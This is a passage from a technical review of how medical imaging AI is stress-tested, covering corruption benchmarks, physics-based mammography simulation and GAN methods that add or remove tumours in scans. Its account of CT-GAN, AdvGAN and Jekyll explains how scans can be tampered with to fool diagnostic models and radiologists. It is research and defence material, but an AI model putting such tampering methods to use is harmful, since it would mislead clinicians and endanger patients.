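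Researchers often choose parameter values by looking at examples. Mielcarz and colleagues did this, and warn that their levels are not calibrated clinical grades. Their noise levels have $\sigma$ at 0.07, 0.08, 0.09, 0.10 and 0.15, so the last step is larger than the other three together. Boone, Biparva and colleagues (2022), in *ROOD-MRI*, also chose levels by eye for their benchmark of networks that outline brain structures. They relied on their experience with multi-hospital studies because hardly anyone had measured how much real scans vary. Their noise levels run from 0.16 to 0.80 times the standard deviation of the image's brightness. A given level, such as level 3, is therefore not comparable between the two studies.

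This arbitrariness carries over into the scores. One of ROOD-MRI's main scores is a weighted average of how much Dice overlap a network loses:

$$\text{degradation} = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} w_s\,(m_0 - m_s)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} w_s}, \qquad w_s = \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^s$$

where $m_0$ is the mean Dice score on clean scans and $m_s$ the mean at severity $s$. The weights $w_s$ fall with severity because extreme faults are rarer in practice.

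Suppose a network scores 0.85 when the noise is at most 0.25, and 0.10 beyond that. ROOD-MRI's noise levels are 0.16, 0.32, 0.48, 0.64 and 0.80, so the network scores 0.85 at the first level and 0.10 at the other four, and its degradation is 0.46. If the levels had been 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25, its degradation would have been zero. A second network that loses 0.1 at every level of both scales would rank above the first on ROOD-MRI's scale and below it on the milder one, so the choice of levels affects the ranking as well as the scores.

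Real networks do show sudden drops in performance like this. When Boone and colleagues doubled the noise from 0.16 to 0.32, the mean Dice score of their U-Net fell by at least half on all three tasks. A benchmark that tested noise only up to 0.16 would have missed this drop.

To make severity levels less arbitrary, *MedFM-Robust* (2026) defines them by structural similarity (SSIM), a measure that equals 1 for identical images and falls as their local brightness, contrast and structure diverge. Level 1 covers SSIM values from 0.90 to 0.98, and level 5 covers 0.50 to 0.59. Corruptions at the same level can still differ in how much they harm a diagnosis. Shifting an image slightly sideways can lower its SSIM a lot while leaving every lesion visible, and a blur that erases one small nodule may hardly lower it.

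Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *MedQ-Deg*, relied on three radiologists instead. For each type of corruption, the radiologists viewed a continuous range of strengths and marked one point where the diagnostic features were still intact and another where diagnosis had become difficult but was still possible. They also reviewed the finished images. The team discarded about 8.3% of its question-and-image pairs because the corruption had destroyed the evidence or the question could be answered without the image. These checks protect label validity much better than SSIM does.

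Liu and colleagues used the images to test 40 general and medical AI models that answer questions about pictures, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. Averaged over the two severities, accuracy fell by 2.0 percentage points for changes in brightness and contrast, 4.6 for motion and 5.4 for scanner artefacts. The average fall over all types was 3.6 points, so even if the milder severity did no damage, the harsher one lowered accuracy by only about 7 points on average. That is a steady loss rather than the "cliff effect" Liu and colleagues describe between the two severities, although the loss may be much larger for particular models and faults.

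None of the severity scales described here accounts for how often each fault occurs. If level 4 noise appears in one scan in ten thousand, a model that fails on it may still be a good choice. Boone and colleagues acknowledge that the weights in their formula should ideally reflect how common each severity is, but their factor of two-thirds is a guess.

### What the corruption benchmarks found

ROOD-MRI contains 11 kinds of change to a scan. Boone and colleagues applied them to three tasks: outlining the hippocampus, the fluid-filled ventricles, and white matter hyperintensities (bright spots associated with small-vessel disease). Noise hurt performance most, with degradations of 0.38, 0.52 and 0.47 on the three tasks. Shifting and rotating the scan had little effect (0.04 or less). On one patient's scan, the U-Net stopped finding any lesions at around the second noise level, while a trained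 person could still outline them at the fifth. Since the evidence was still in the image, it is fair to count the U-Net's misses as errors.

Some faults also made the network find lesions that weren't there. Smoothing led it to label parts of the skull as white matter lesions. Ghosting placed bright copies of the skull over the brain, and the network sometimes labelled these as lesions too. A false lesion may be harder for a hospital to notice than a missed one, because the total lesion volume can still look plausible.

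Scores on clean scans were a poor guide to how networks would handle some faults. On the ventricles, the U-Net had a Dice score of 0.96 on clean scans, and UNETR, which has a transformer in place of the usual convolutional encoder, had 0.97. The strongest smoothing cut the U-Net's score to 0.04, while UNETR's stayed above 0.50 at every level of smoothing. *MID* (2026), which proposes a way to monitor segmentation quality without expert outlines, applies the benchmark's ghosting, noise and motion artefacts to prostate scans.

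MedMNIST-C covers many more kinds of image. Di Salvo and colleagues trained five standard networks on each of the 12 collections and tested them on clean images and on images corrupted at five severities. The table shows balanced accuracy in percent, averaged over all collections. The last column is their measure of how much accuracy each network lost relative to AlexNet, an old network.

| Network | Clean | Corrupted | Relative loss (AlexNet = 100) |
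|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 78.7 | 62.9 | 100 |
| ResNet50 | 75.4 | 56.2 | 166 |
| DenseNet121 | 79.8 | 59.4 | 148 |
| VGG16 | 80.5 | 65.9 | 114 |
| ViT-B/16 | 78.9 | 72.0 | 60 |

ViT-B/16, a transformer, lost by far the fewest points and scored six points higher than VGG16 on corrupted images, which is a large lead. The ranking of the other networks depends on how their losses are calculated. VGG16 lost fewer points than AlexNet (14.6 versus 15.8), and ResNet50 lost fewer than DenseNet121, but the last column reverses both rankings. This is probably because Di Salvo and colleagues divide each network's loss by AlexNet's separately for each corruption and then average the ratios. A corruption that barely affects AlexNet produces a very large ratio, which can dominate the average.

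Developers can also train for a corruption benchmark. Di Salvo and colleagues added corrupted images to the training set of another network, which raised its AUROC on corrupted test images by an average of 9.2 percentage points. When they trained it on some categories of corruption and tested it on the remaining category, the gain was 4.0 points, about the same as the 3.9 from RandAugment, a generic method not designed for medical scanners. Over half of the improvement therefore came from training on the same kinds of fault that appeared in the test.

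Boone and colleagues found a similar limit for severity. Training on noisy scans cut the hippocampus network's degradation under noise from 0.38 to 0.01, but only when the training scans included noise about as strong as that in the test scans. Performance dropped sharply on scans noisier than any in training. A good score on a published benchmark is therefore weaker evidence if the developer trained on the same corruption formulas. Testers who want to know how a model handles unfamiliar faults should keep some corruptions secret.

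Training on more scans doesn't guarantee stability either. Mielcarz and colleagues applied their seven corruptions to brain scans and measured how much the internal representations of five pretrained networks changed. The most stable was 3DINO, trained on about 100,000 scans of many organs. NeuroVFM, trained on 5.24 million brain scans and related images, was less stable. The networks differed in design as well as training data, so the experiment doesn't establish why their stability differed. The changes in representations also only partly matched the loss of performance on a separate tumour-outlining task, which is a reason to test the diagnostic output itself.

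### Rankings under corruptions and pixel attacks

If the same models did well under corruptions and pixel attacks, a tester could run just one kind of test. Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero (2026), in *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging*, compared four small networks on both. One was their own ZACH-ViT, a transformer that does not use the patches' positions in the image. They trained each network on seven MedMNIST collections with only 50 images per class, and repeated the training five times. The corruptions were noise, blur, altered brightness and contrast, JPEG compression and blanked-out areas, at three severities. The attacks were FGSM and 10-step PGD with budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. For each collection they ranked the networks from 1 (best) to 4, and the table shows the average ranks.

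| Network | Clean | Corruptions | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZACH-ViT | 1.57 | 1.57 | 2.00 | 2.29 |
| TransMIL | 1.71 | 2.00 | 2.43 | 2.86 |
| ABMIL | 3.29 | 3.14 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| Minimal-ViT | 3.43 | 3.29 | 2.57 | 2.86 |

The networks rank in the same order on corrupted images as on clean ones. Under PGD attacks the order changes, and ABMIL moves from third place to first. Taken at face value, this means that anyone using a corruption test to choose the network most resistant to attacks would have chosen the wrong one.

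The PGD ranking deserves little weight, though, because every network failed. On the two tasks with two possible answers, where guessing scores 0.5, no network scored above 0.31 under PGD. Results for the smallest budget alone might have separated the networks better, but Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero report averages over all four budgets.

The ranking also changes if the score is the share of clean performance that a network keeps. ABMIL then comes first under both kinds of test, keeping 96% under corruptions and 30% under PGD, compared with 92% and 18% for ZACH-ViT. But ABMIL's clean performance was lower. On blood cell images it scored 0.23, against 0.60 for ZACH-ViT, and a network that performs poorly on clean images is of no use to a hospital, even if it keeps more of that performance under test.

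Other evidence suggests that the two kinds of robustness overlap somewhat. In a 2018 brain-scan experiment by Paschali and colleagues, DenseNet did better than U-Net under both noise and attack. Mouton and colleagues found that adversarial training also helped against simulated faults on four of five tasks. But these studies compared too few networks to assume that passing one test predicts passing the other. Whether corruption scores predict the drop in accuracy at a new hospital is a separate question, and a more important one for patients.

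### Simulating the whole examination

A corruption can only degrade a scan that already exists. To see how a model would handle the same breast with a larger tumour, or the same tumour in a denser breast, the tester has to simulate the patient.

The FDA's own researchers have built such a system for mammography, the Virtual Imaging Clinical Trial for Regulatory Evaluation (VICTRE). In 2018 a team led by the FDA's Aldo Badano used it to compare ordinary mammography with breast tomosynthesis, which combines X-ray views from several angles. Their 2,986 digital patients reproduced the result of a clinical study with hundreds of women. VICTRE has since become the basis for testing AI. Sizikova, Saharkhiz and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge-based in silico models and dataset for the comparative evaluation of mammography*, used it to build M-SYNTH, a dataset of simulated mammograms. The steps were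 as follows:

1. Generate a digital breast. A program draws random values for features such as shape and the amount of glandular tissue, from distributions based on physical and biological measurements, and builds a 3D model from them.
2. Compress the breast, as a mammography machine does. Mechanical simulation software treats fat and glandular tissue as materials of different stiffness.
3. Insert a mass in half of the breasts. The masses are spiculated, meaning that thin spikes radiate from them, as in many cancers. The program chooses the location at random from sites near the ends of the milk ducts.
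4. Simulate the X-rays. The program follows billions of individual X-ray photons through the breast.
5. Simulate the detector. The program converts the photons that arrive into pixel values, and adds electronic noise.

The X-ray step uses the Monte Carlo method, which imitates a physical process by repeatedly drawing random numbers. In a uniform material, a photon has a probability $e^{-\mu d}$ of travelling a distance $d$ without hitting anything, where $\mu$ measures how strongly the material absorbs and scatters X-rays. The program can therefore draw a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and set the distance to the next collision at

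$$d = -\frac{\ln u}{\mu}$$

It then draws more random numbers to determine whether the photon is absorbed or changes direction. Dense tissue has a larger $\mu$, so fewer photons get through and that part of the image looks whiter. A full dose for a fatty breast takes about 22 billion photons. The image is grainy without a separate noise formula because the number of photons reaching each pixel is random. Reducing the dose to a fifth raises this noise relative to the signal by a factor of about $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.2$.

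Sizikova and colleagues modelled the machine on one by Siemens, including its X-ray source, the grid that blocks scattered rays, and its selenium detector. They varied these factors:

| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Breast density | Fatty, scattered, heterogeneously dense, extremely dense |
| Mass radius | 5, 7 and 9 mm |
| Mass density | 1.0, 1.06 and 1.1 times that of glandular tissue |
| X-ray dose | 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the recommended dose |

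The dataset has 1,200 digital breasts, 300 for each breast density, and nearly 45,000 images. The two denser types have no 9 mm masses because these breasts were too small to hold them.

### How AI performance varied in M-SYNTH

Sizikova and colleagues trained a common image network, EfficientNet-B0, to detect masses in simulated mammograms. It was better at detecting larger and denser masses. In most comparisons it did best in fatty breasts and worst in extremely dense ones, as human readers do. Its performance also declined as the difference in breast density between the training and test images grew.

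The dose results are less clear. According to the paper's abstract, performance drops as exposure decreases but peaks below the recommended dose, while the effect is minimal according to the results section. The dose experiment used 7 mm masses in fatty breasts, where detection is easier, so the network may have had plenty of signal even at a fifth of the dose. Repeating it with smaller masses in dense breasts would better test whether a clinic could safely lower the dose.

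Each test set had only 50 images. An AUROC of 0.8 measured on 50 images, half of them with a mass, has a 95% margin of error of roughly ±0.12. Comparisons that reuse the same breasts, such as those between doses, are more precise, but small differences between breast types could easily be due to chance.

The team also trained the network on 410 real mammograms from INbreast, a Portuguese dataset, and tested it on the simulated ones. Its AUROC was generally lower, but the trends were similar. This is encouraging, because the same simulated cases were hard for a network trained only on real mammograms. But it is a modest check on realism, since almost any sensible simulation would make a large, dense mass easier to find than a small, faint one.

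### The case for simulation over generated images

Allyn reported that Badano, the last author of the M-SYNTH paper, argued at the Radiological Society of North America's 2025 meeting that there will never be enough patient images to test every promising algorithm. Badano added that some kinds of synthetic data are more reliable than others. The FDA's *Addressing the Limitations of Medical Data in AI* also presents synthetic data as a supplement to patient data, and lists M-SYNTH, VICTRE and the X-ray simulator among the agency's tools for developers.

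Sizikova, Badano and their co-authors prefer to do this kind of testing with what they call knowledge-based simulation, which builds the patient from anatomy and physics. A GAN or diffusion model learns from existing images instead. One advantage of simulation is that the tester knows exactly what the digital patient contains. Patient records rarely give the precise outline of a mass, and experts who draw it later make mistakes. In M-SYNTH, the program inserts the mass, so the tester knows exactly which voxels belong to it. The label of an image from a generative model records only what the tester requested.

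A tester can also change one factor and keep everything else the same. X-raying one woman five times at different doses just to test software would be unethical, but a tester can simulate as many scans of a digital breast as necessary. If the AI finds the mass at full dose and misses it at 40%, the lower dose is the only systematic difference between the two images.

They also argue that a generative model trained only on mammograms can't recover the depth of a mass. A mammogram adds up the absorption along each X-ray's path, so two breasts with the same mass at different depths can produce nearly identical images. The model also learns the noise and quirks of the machines in its training data. A simulated breast has a definite 3D structure, so the tester can image it again with another detector, or from several angles with tomosynthesis.

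This argument is strongest for tests that change the scanner. If a hospital only wants more images like those from its existing machine, it doesn't matter much that a generative model has learned that machine's quirks. Sizikova and colleagues also concede that generative models can be faster than detailed simulations, which need a lot of computing.

Knowing what a simulated patient contains does not always settle whether the AI made a mistake. A 5 mm mass may be present in a dense digital breast but invisible in the low-dose image, and missing it is then no more clearly a mistake than missing a nodule that blur has erased. The label "mass present" is still true of the breast, and it is useful for finding where the scanner and AI together stop detecting cancers.

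M-SYNTH does not always isolate one factor either. Its denser breasts are also smaller, to match population statistics. Extremely dense breasts are 3.5 cm thick after compression and fatty ones 6 cm, and the two densest types receive X-rays at a slightly higher voltage. Comparing fatty and dense breasts therefore mixes the effects of density, size and voltage. A tester could simulate breasts of equal size to separate them, but the set would then be less like a real population.

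### The objection that simulated anatomy is too uniform

A simulation varies only in ways that someone programmed. M-SYNTH has one type of lesion, spiculated masses, and leaves out microcalcifications, the tiny calcium deposits that are another common sign of breast cancer. It has one detector design and one direction of compression. Real breasts can also have scars, implants, cysts and skin folds, and a model that fails on any of these could still do well on M-SYNTH. Sizikova and colleagues acknowledge that simulated tests may miss variability found in patients and may not show how well an AI would perform in real use. Researchers have measured similarly limited variation in simulated head CT.

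To check realism, Sizikova and colleagues compared the pixel values of M-SYNTH and INbreast images using five statistics, including the mean, variance and skewness, and found reasonably good agreement. This can't establish that the M-SYNTH images are realistic, because the statistics ignore where each pixel is. Shuffling all the pixels of a mammogram would make it look like static but leave all five statistics unchanged. Sizikova and colleagues recommend a more detailed comparison that includes texture and shape.

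Uniform anatomy probably distorts some results more than others. An estimate of how many cancers an AI will miss could be badly wrong if the simulator omits unusual patients. A comparison of two doses in the same breasts needs much less variety, because the same anatomy is missing at both doses. Even that comparison could mislead if lower doses mainly hide the kinds of lesion that the simulator leaves out. Microcalcifications are a likely example, because they are small and easily lost in noise.

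## Lesions added or removed by generative adversarial networks

Unlike a simulator, a GAN learns from patients' images what lesions look like. It can then add a lesion to a real patient's scan or paint over an existing one. The main experiments with mammograms, CT scans and X-rays date from 2018 to 2021, when GANs were the standard tool. Osuala and colleagues reviewed 164 publications that used GANs or related training in cancer imaging alone. Diffusion models have since largely replaced GANs. Akbar, Wang and Eklund (2023), in *Beware of diffusion models for synthesizing medical images*, wrote that diffusion had overtaken GANs in general image generation but was still fairly rare in medicine. *Clinically Aware Synthetic Image Generation for Concept Coverage in Chest X-ray Models* (2026) describes its adoption in medicine. The GAN experiments still matter because they showed that the right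 answer for an image is no longer clear once any generator has changed the disease in it.

### Translating a whole image

The simplest way to teach a network to add cancer would be to show it the same breast with and without a tumour, but such pairs hardly exist. CycleGAN, introduced by Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017) in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, learns from two unpaired collections instead. The paper's examples included horses and zebras, but the collections could equally be healthy mammograms $X$ and mammograms with cancer $Y$. CycleGAN would then train a generator $G$ to turn a healthy image into one that resembles those in $Y$, and a generator $F$ to turn an image with cancer into a healthy-looking one. Each generator has its own discriminator.

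The ordinary GAN objective would let $G$ ignore the patient and return any breast with cancer, since the discriminator only checks whether the result looks like a member of $Y$. Zhu and colleagues therefore added a cycle-consistency loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cyc}}(G,F) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\|F(G(x)) - x\|_1\big] + \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\|G(F(y)) - y\|_1\big]$$

The symbol $\|\cdot\|_1$ means the sum of the absolute differences between pixels. The first term adds a tumour to a healthy image, removes it again and compares the result with the original. The second does the same in the opposite order. The full objective is

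$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}}(G,D_Y) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}}(F,D_X) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cyc}}(G,F)$$

where $D_X$ and $D_Y$ are the discriminators and $\lambda$, which Zhu and colleagues set to 10, controls how strictly the two generators must undo each other. The cycle loss preserves the patient's anatomy, but it doesn't check that what $G$ added is a tumour. Only $D_Y$ pushes towards that.

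Becker, Jendele and colleagues (2018), in *Injecting and removing malignant features in mammography with CycleGAN*, trained a CycleGAN on 680 mammograms from 334 patients and tested three radiologists instead of a diagnostic model. The radiologists viewed 30 original and 30 altered images, all shrunk to 256×256 pixels, rated the likelihood of cancer and said which images they thought a computer had altered. One radiologist's AUROC for cancer was 0.85 on the originals and 0.63 on the altered images, while the other two did about equally well on both. Only the first radiologist recognised altered images better than chance, and only slightly (AUROC 0.66).

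In a second round, with 72 images at 512×408 pixels, all three radiologists detected cancer less accurately on altered images, with AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.69, compared with 0.77 to 0.84 on the originals. But they could now recognise the altered images, with AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.97. Becker and colleagues attribute this to the higher resolution, which made the GAN's grid-like artefacts easier to see. The radiologists had also seen the first-round results and knew roughly which artefacts to expect, so the experiment can't separate the effect of resolution from that of prior knowledge.

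Becker and colleagues scored the altered images against the original diagnosis, so a GAN that made every healthy image look diseased and every diseased image look healthy would lower a radiologist's AUROC from 0.8 to about 0.2. The radiologists' AUROCs stayed above 0.5, so many of the alterations either didn't change what they saw or only made the image ambiguous.

### Filling in a masked region

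CycleGAN may change any part of the image. To confine the change to one place, a tester can cut a hole in the scan and have a GAN fill it in. Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019), in *CT-GAN*, did this with CT scans of the lungs. They trained one GAN on nodules 10 to 16 mm across and another on benign nodules smaller than 3 mm, so that the first fills a hole with a large nodule and the second with almost healthy tissue. The steps are as follows:

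1. Choose a location, either at random near the middle of a lung or with a nodule-detection program, and cut out a small block around it.
2. Rescale the block to a cube of 32×32×32 voxels, increase its contrast, and blank out the central 16×16×16 voxels.
3. Have the generator fill in the blank to fit the surrounding tissue. During training, the discriminator also sees the surroundings, so it can reject a nodule that doesn't fit.
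4. Undo the rescaling, add noise like that in the rest of the scan, and blend the block back in.

Three radiologists with two to seven years' experience diagnosed 80 scans, unaware that Mirsky and colleagues had altered 60 of them. Each radiologist read 30 scans with added nodules and 30 from which the GAN had removed every nodule. They diagnosed cancer in 89 of the 90 readings with added nodules and missed it in 81 of the 90 readings with removed ones. The network that had won a $1 million lung cancer competition in 2017 classified all 20 unaltered scans correctly. It found cancer in all 30 scans with added nodules and missed it in 26 of the 30 with removed ones. (The paper's text says that the network was wrong every time, but its table contradicts this.)

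The radiologists then learned about the alterations and read 20 more scans. They still mistook most of the fake nodules for real ones (the paper gives both 60% and 70%) and missed about nine in ten removals.

Filling in a removed region of the scan worked much better than pasting in a real nodule. Mirsky and colleagues pasted ten real cancerous nodules into healthy scans at automatically chosen locations. One of the radiologists recognised all ten as fakes, but also rejected three of ten genuine scans. The pasted blocks cut through airways, and their noise didn't match the rest of the scan.

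### Rewarding the generator for fooling a model

CycleGAN and CT-GAN don't use any information about the diagnostic model, so whether they fool it depends on how well they imitate disease. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, instead put the tested model into the training objective. In their method, AdvGAN, the generator takes an image $x$ and produces a perturbation $G(x)$, which the program adds to the image. The combined loss is

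$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge}}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = \mathbb{E}_x\,\ell_f\big(x+G(x),\,t\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge}} = \mathbb{E}_x \max\big(0,\ \|G(x)\|_2 - c\big)$$

Here $\ell_f$ is the loss of the tested model $f$, and $t$ is the wrong answer the tester wants, so the first term is small when the model gives that answer. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}}$ is the basic GAN objective, with altered images in place of generated ones, and keeps the result looking real. The hinge term is zero until the overall size of the perturbation, $\|G(x)\|_2$, exceeds a chosen limit $c$, and then grows. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ need to be high enough to keep the images from looking odd, but low enough that the images still fool the model.

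The discriminator compares the altered images with real images of the original class, so an altered healthy mammogram should still look healthy and keep its correct label. AdvGAN is therefore closer to a fast version of the pixel attacks described earlier than to a method for adding tumours. Training requires access to the tested model, but afterwards the generator can alter 1,000 images in less than a hundredth of a second, compared with over three hours for the optimisation methods of the time. Xiao and colleagues tested AdvGAN on handwritten digits and everyday photographs. On digits, it fooled the model in 98.3% of cases with the full loss and 91.1% without the GAN term.

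Mangaokar, Pu and colleagues (2021), in *Jekyll*, also trained a generator with feedback from a classifier, but they wanted the disease to be visible. They started from CycleGAN and added two terms to its loss. One penalises the generator when a disease classifier doesn't find the requested disease. The other uses features from a network trained to recognise individual patients to penalise changes that make the image look like someone else's. They used their own networks for both terms because they assumed no access to the diagnostic model. To measure success, they trained a separate disease classifier on other patients. The table shows the percentage of altered images in which this classifier found the requested disease.

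| Disease added | CycleGAN alone | Jekyll |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart (chest X-ray) | 45.2 | 82.8 |
| Fluid around the lungs (chest X-ray) | 44.2 | 95.7 |
| Advanced diabetic eye disease (retina) | 96.7 | 100 |

According to this classifier, CycleGAN alone failed to add the disease to more than half of the X-rays. A tester who labelled all of its output "enlarged heart" would have counted many of the generator's failures as errors by the diagnostic model.

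### The Pittsburgh mammography study

Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, tested both a diagnostic model and radiologists on altered mammograms. They used 4,346 images from 1,284 women screened at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center between 2007 and 2014. Biopsies had confirmed cancer in 366 women, and the other 918 had no sign of cancer for at least another year. The team assigned 80% of the women to the training set, 10% to validation and 10% to testing. They shrank the images from up to 4096×3328 pixels to 1728×1408, which was still large for a GAN at the time.

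The diagnostic model was based on VGG11, a standard image network. Because a lesion takes up little of the breast, the model used the strongest response anywhere in the image instead of the average. It reached an AUROC of 0.82 on 438 test images, which is modest by current standards.

Zhou and colleagues trained one generator to remove cancer and another to add it. Each generator takes a real mammogram and returns an altered version. It first learned to copy its input, and then trained against a discriminator to make images that resembled the other class. To limit the changes, the loss included the squared difference between the altered image $y'$ and the original $y$, relative to the original:

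$$\frac{\|y' - y\|_2^2}{\|y\|_2^2}$$

The discriminator started as a copy of the trained diagnostic model, except for its last layer. This saved training time but also meant the generators learned from features that the tested model used.

The team then altered every test image and, among those the model had initially classified correctly at a threshold of 0.5, counted how often its answer changed.

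| Alteration | Initially correct | Wrong about the patient afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer removed | 44 of 74 | 42 (95.5%) |
| Cancer added | 319 of 364 | 209 (65.5%) |
| Both | 363 of 438 | 251 (69.1%) |

The overall figure of 69.1% depends on the mix of cases, and with equal numbers of additions and removals, the two rates would average about 80%. Zhou and colleagues also say, based on a difference in AUROC, that high-resolution images were more likely to fool the model. The attack success rates don't support this, because at 1024×832 pixels the model changed its answer for 240 of 346 initially correct images, or 69.4%.

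Five breast radiologists then judged whether images were real. They first looked at real mammograms to get used to the reduced resolution, and then judged 436 images, half of them altered. After that, they trained on 100 examples, each showing an original, its altered version and the difference between them, without any explanation. Finally, they judged 440 new images, half of them altered. The table shows the percentage of each kind of image that they identified correctly.

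| Radiologist (years in breast imaging) | Altered, before training | Real, before | Altered, after | Real, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (14) | 29 | 94 | 30 | 85 |
| 2 (13) | 51 | 65 | 65 | 49 |
| 3 (12) | 35 | 100 | 51 | 97 |
| 4 (7) | 71 | 94 | 70 | 95 |
| 5 (under 1) | 44 | 61 | 27 | 65 |

The paper's abstract reports the range before training, 29% to 71%. After training, the range was 27% to 70%. Radiologist 3 clearly improved. Radiologist 2 spotted more altered images but also mistook more real ones for altered, and her overall accuracy went from 58% to 57%, so she had probably just become more suspicious. The least experienced radiologist got worse at spotting altered images.

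Radiologist 4's results are the most informative about the GAN. She spotted about 70% of the altered images and accepted about 95% of the real ones as genuine, so most of the alterations must have left visible traces. The other radiologists may have missed these traces or not known what they meant.

### Two possible right answers

A model that answers "no cancer" after a cancer has been removed from an image misses the patient's disease, but has arguably read the image correctly, because a good radiologist would give the same answer if no sign of the tumour were left. The same is true when the cancer is blurred away.

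Zhou and colleagues used both standards. They counted the 251 changed answers as failures, but they gave the altered images new labels when they calculated the AUROC, which came to 0.94. Swapping every label turns an AUROC into one minus its value, so the same scores would have an AUROC of 0.06 if the labels were the patients' real diagnoses. The choice of label changes every result:

| Altered images | Right by the patient's diagnosis | Right by the intended content |
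|---|---|---|
| Cancer removed (44) | 2 | 42 |
| Cancer added (319) | 110 | 209 |
| Both (363) | 112 (30.9%) | 251 (69.1%) |
| AUROC, all 438 | 0.06 | 0.94 |

If the patient's real diagnosis counts as the right answer, the attack success rate can't show which model is better at diagnosis, because a better model can score worse. If the generator removes and adds tumours perfectly, a model that reads every image perfectly will be wrong about every patient, for an attack success rate of 100%. A program that always answers "no cancer" will have a rate of zero, because it was right only about healthy patients before the images were altered, and its answer never changes.

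It can still show how much harm an intruder could do by altering scans, which Becker, Mirsky, Mangaokar and their colleagues were studying. But improving the diagnostic model won't help much against a convincing fake. Mirsky and colleagues say the best way to detect tampering is for the scanner to digitally sign each scan, so that software can detect any later change.

The intended content is the better standard for testing diagnostic skill, and the Pittsburgh model did rather well by it. The model found 65.5% of the added cancers, compared with 59.5% of the real ones. This comparison is fair only if the altered images really show cancer, but Zhou and colleagues never asked the radiologists to diagnose them. In the 110 images that the model still classified as "no cancer", it may have missed a visible tumour, or the generator may have failed to add one.

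Even a moderate number of generator failures can distort the result. Let $q$ be the share of images in which the generator succeeds in adding a visible tumour, $s$ the model's sensitivity to such tumours, and $f$ its false-alarm rate on the rest. The tester will measure a sensitivity of

$$s_{\text{measured}} = q\,s + (1-q)\,f$$

With $q = 0.8$, $s = 0.95$ and $f = 0.1$, this is only 0.78, so an excellent model looks mediocre because a fifth of the labels are wrong.

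### Checking what an altered image shows

The most direct way to check whether a network has added or removed a lesion is to have radiologists diagnose the altered images, mixed with real ones, without telling them which are which. Asking them whether each image is real is a different test, because an image can look fake and still show an obvious tumour, or look natural and show none.

In the CT-GAN study, the radiologists agreed that about a third of the added nodules needed immediate surgery or a biopsy and that all needed follow-up. For Jekyll, three hospital physicians looked at chest X-rays, and a majority of them saw an enlarged heart in 80% of 50 altered images and 88% of 50 real images of patients with the condition. Mangaokar and colleagues report no statistically significant difference, but with so few images the true gap could be as large as 20 percentage points. They also showed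 the physicians only those real and altered images that their own classifier rated at least 80% likely to show the disease. Without this selection, the physicians would probably have seen an enlarged heart in a smaller share of the images.

The physicians didn't see the disease in 12% of the real X-rays that were supposed to show it, so 88% is a fairer target for a generator than 100%.

Because no biopsy can confirm an added cancer, a label such as "a radiologist would recall this patient for more tests" is easier to defend than "malignant". Removals are harder to check, because a radiologist who sees nothing may have missed a faint remnant that the model can detect.

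A tester who adds a nodule by filling in a region of a scan knows which voxels changed. If the diagnostic model marks suspicious areas, the tester can check whether it marked the added nodule or something else. Knowing the position doesn't prove that the nodule looks like cancer, however. Pasting in a biopsy-confirmed tumour would give a better label, but the experiment by Mirsky and colleagues shows how easily the joins reveal that it was pasted in.

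The easiest way to check generated images is with an independent model, which can examine thousands of them. Mangaokar and colleagues kept the patients separate, but the classifier that judged the images had the same design (DenseNet-121) as the one used to train the generator. Bortsova and colleagues found that computed pixel changes often fool other networks of the same design, even ones trained on different images. Some of Jekyll's success rate could therefore come from patterns that no physician would see. The judging classifier was also only about 80% accurate on real X-rays for both chest conditions. Discarding every image that such a classifier rejects would leave mostly easy ones.

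The generators in the Pittsburgh study were not independent of the tested model, because the discriminator began as a copy of it. They may therefore have learned to exaggerate the features that the model uses, which would explain why the model's AUROC was higher on the altered images (0.94) than on the real ones (0.82). A different diagnostic model might have changed its classifications much less often, but Zhou and colleagues tested only one.

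In practice, radiologists could diagnose a random sample of the altered images to estimate $q$. An independent model could then screen the rest for obvious failures.

### Changes that nobody requested

A GAN can also change the diagnosis when it isn't supposed to. In *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) trained CycleGANs to convert one type of brain MRI (FLAIR) into another (T1). The conversion should leave any tumour in place. Half of the FLAIR training images contained tumours, and the researchers varied the share of T1 training images with tumours from 0% to 100%. They then converted 300 new images and used a separate classifier to check the results for tumours.

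The CycleGAN produced more tumours, in healthy brains as well as diseased ones, when more of the T1 training images contained them. If every real T1 image shown to the discriminator contains a tumour, an image without one looks fake, so the generator learns to add one. The exact percentages are unreliable because the classifier was only 80% accurate, but the paper's example images clearly show tumours appearing and disappearing.

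Testers can use a GAN to make their images look as if they came from another hospital's scanner. If the GAN is trained on images from both hospitals and cancer is more common in the other hospital's set, it may add tumours along with the scanner's appearance. The tester will then count correct detections as false alarms. Balancing the proportion of diseased patients in the two sets should reduce the problem, but only for diseases that the tester knows about.

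A CycleGAN that removes a tumour from an image may leave invisible traces of it. The cycle loss requires a second generator to restore the original tumour from the healthy-looking image, so that image has to contain information about the tumour. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, found this kind of hidden information in maps that a CycleGAN had made from aerial photographs. When the CycleGAN turned a map back into a photograph, it restored black dots on a white roof, although the map showed the roof as solid grey. The information was in a faint, fine-grained pattern, and noise of about three grey levels or ordinary JPEG compression was enough to destroy it.

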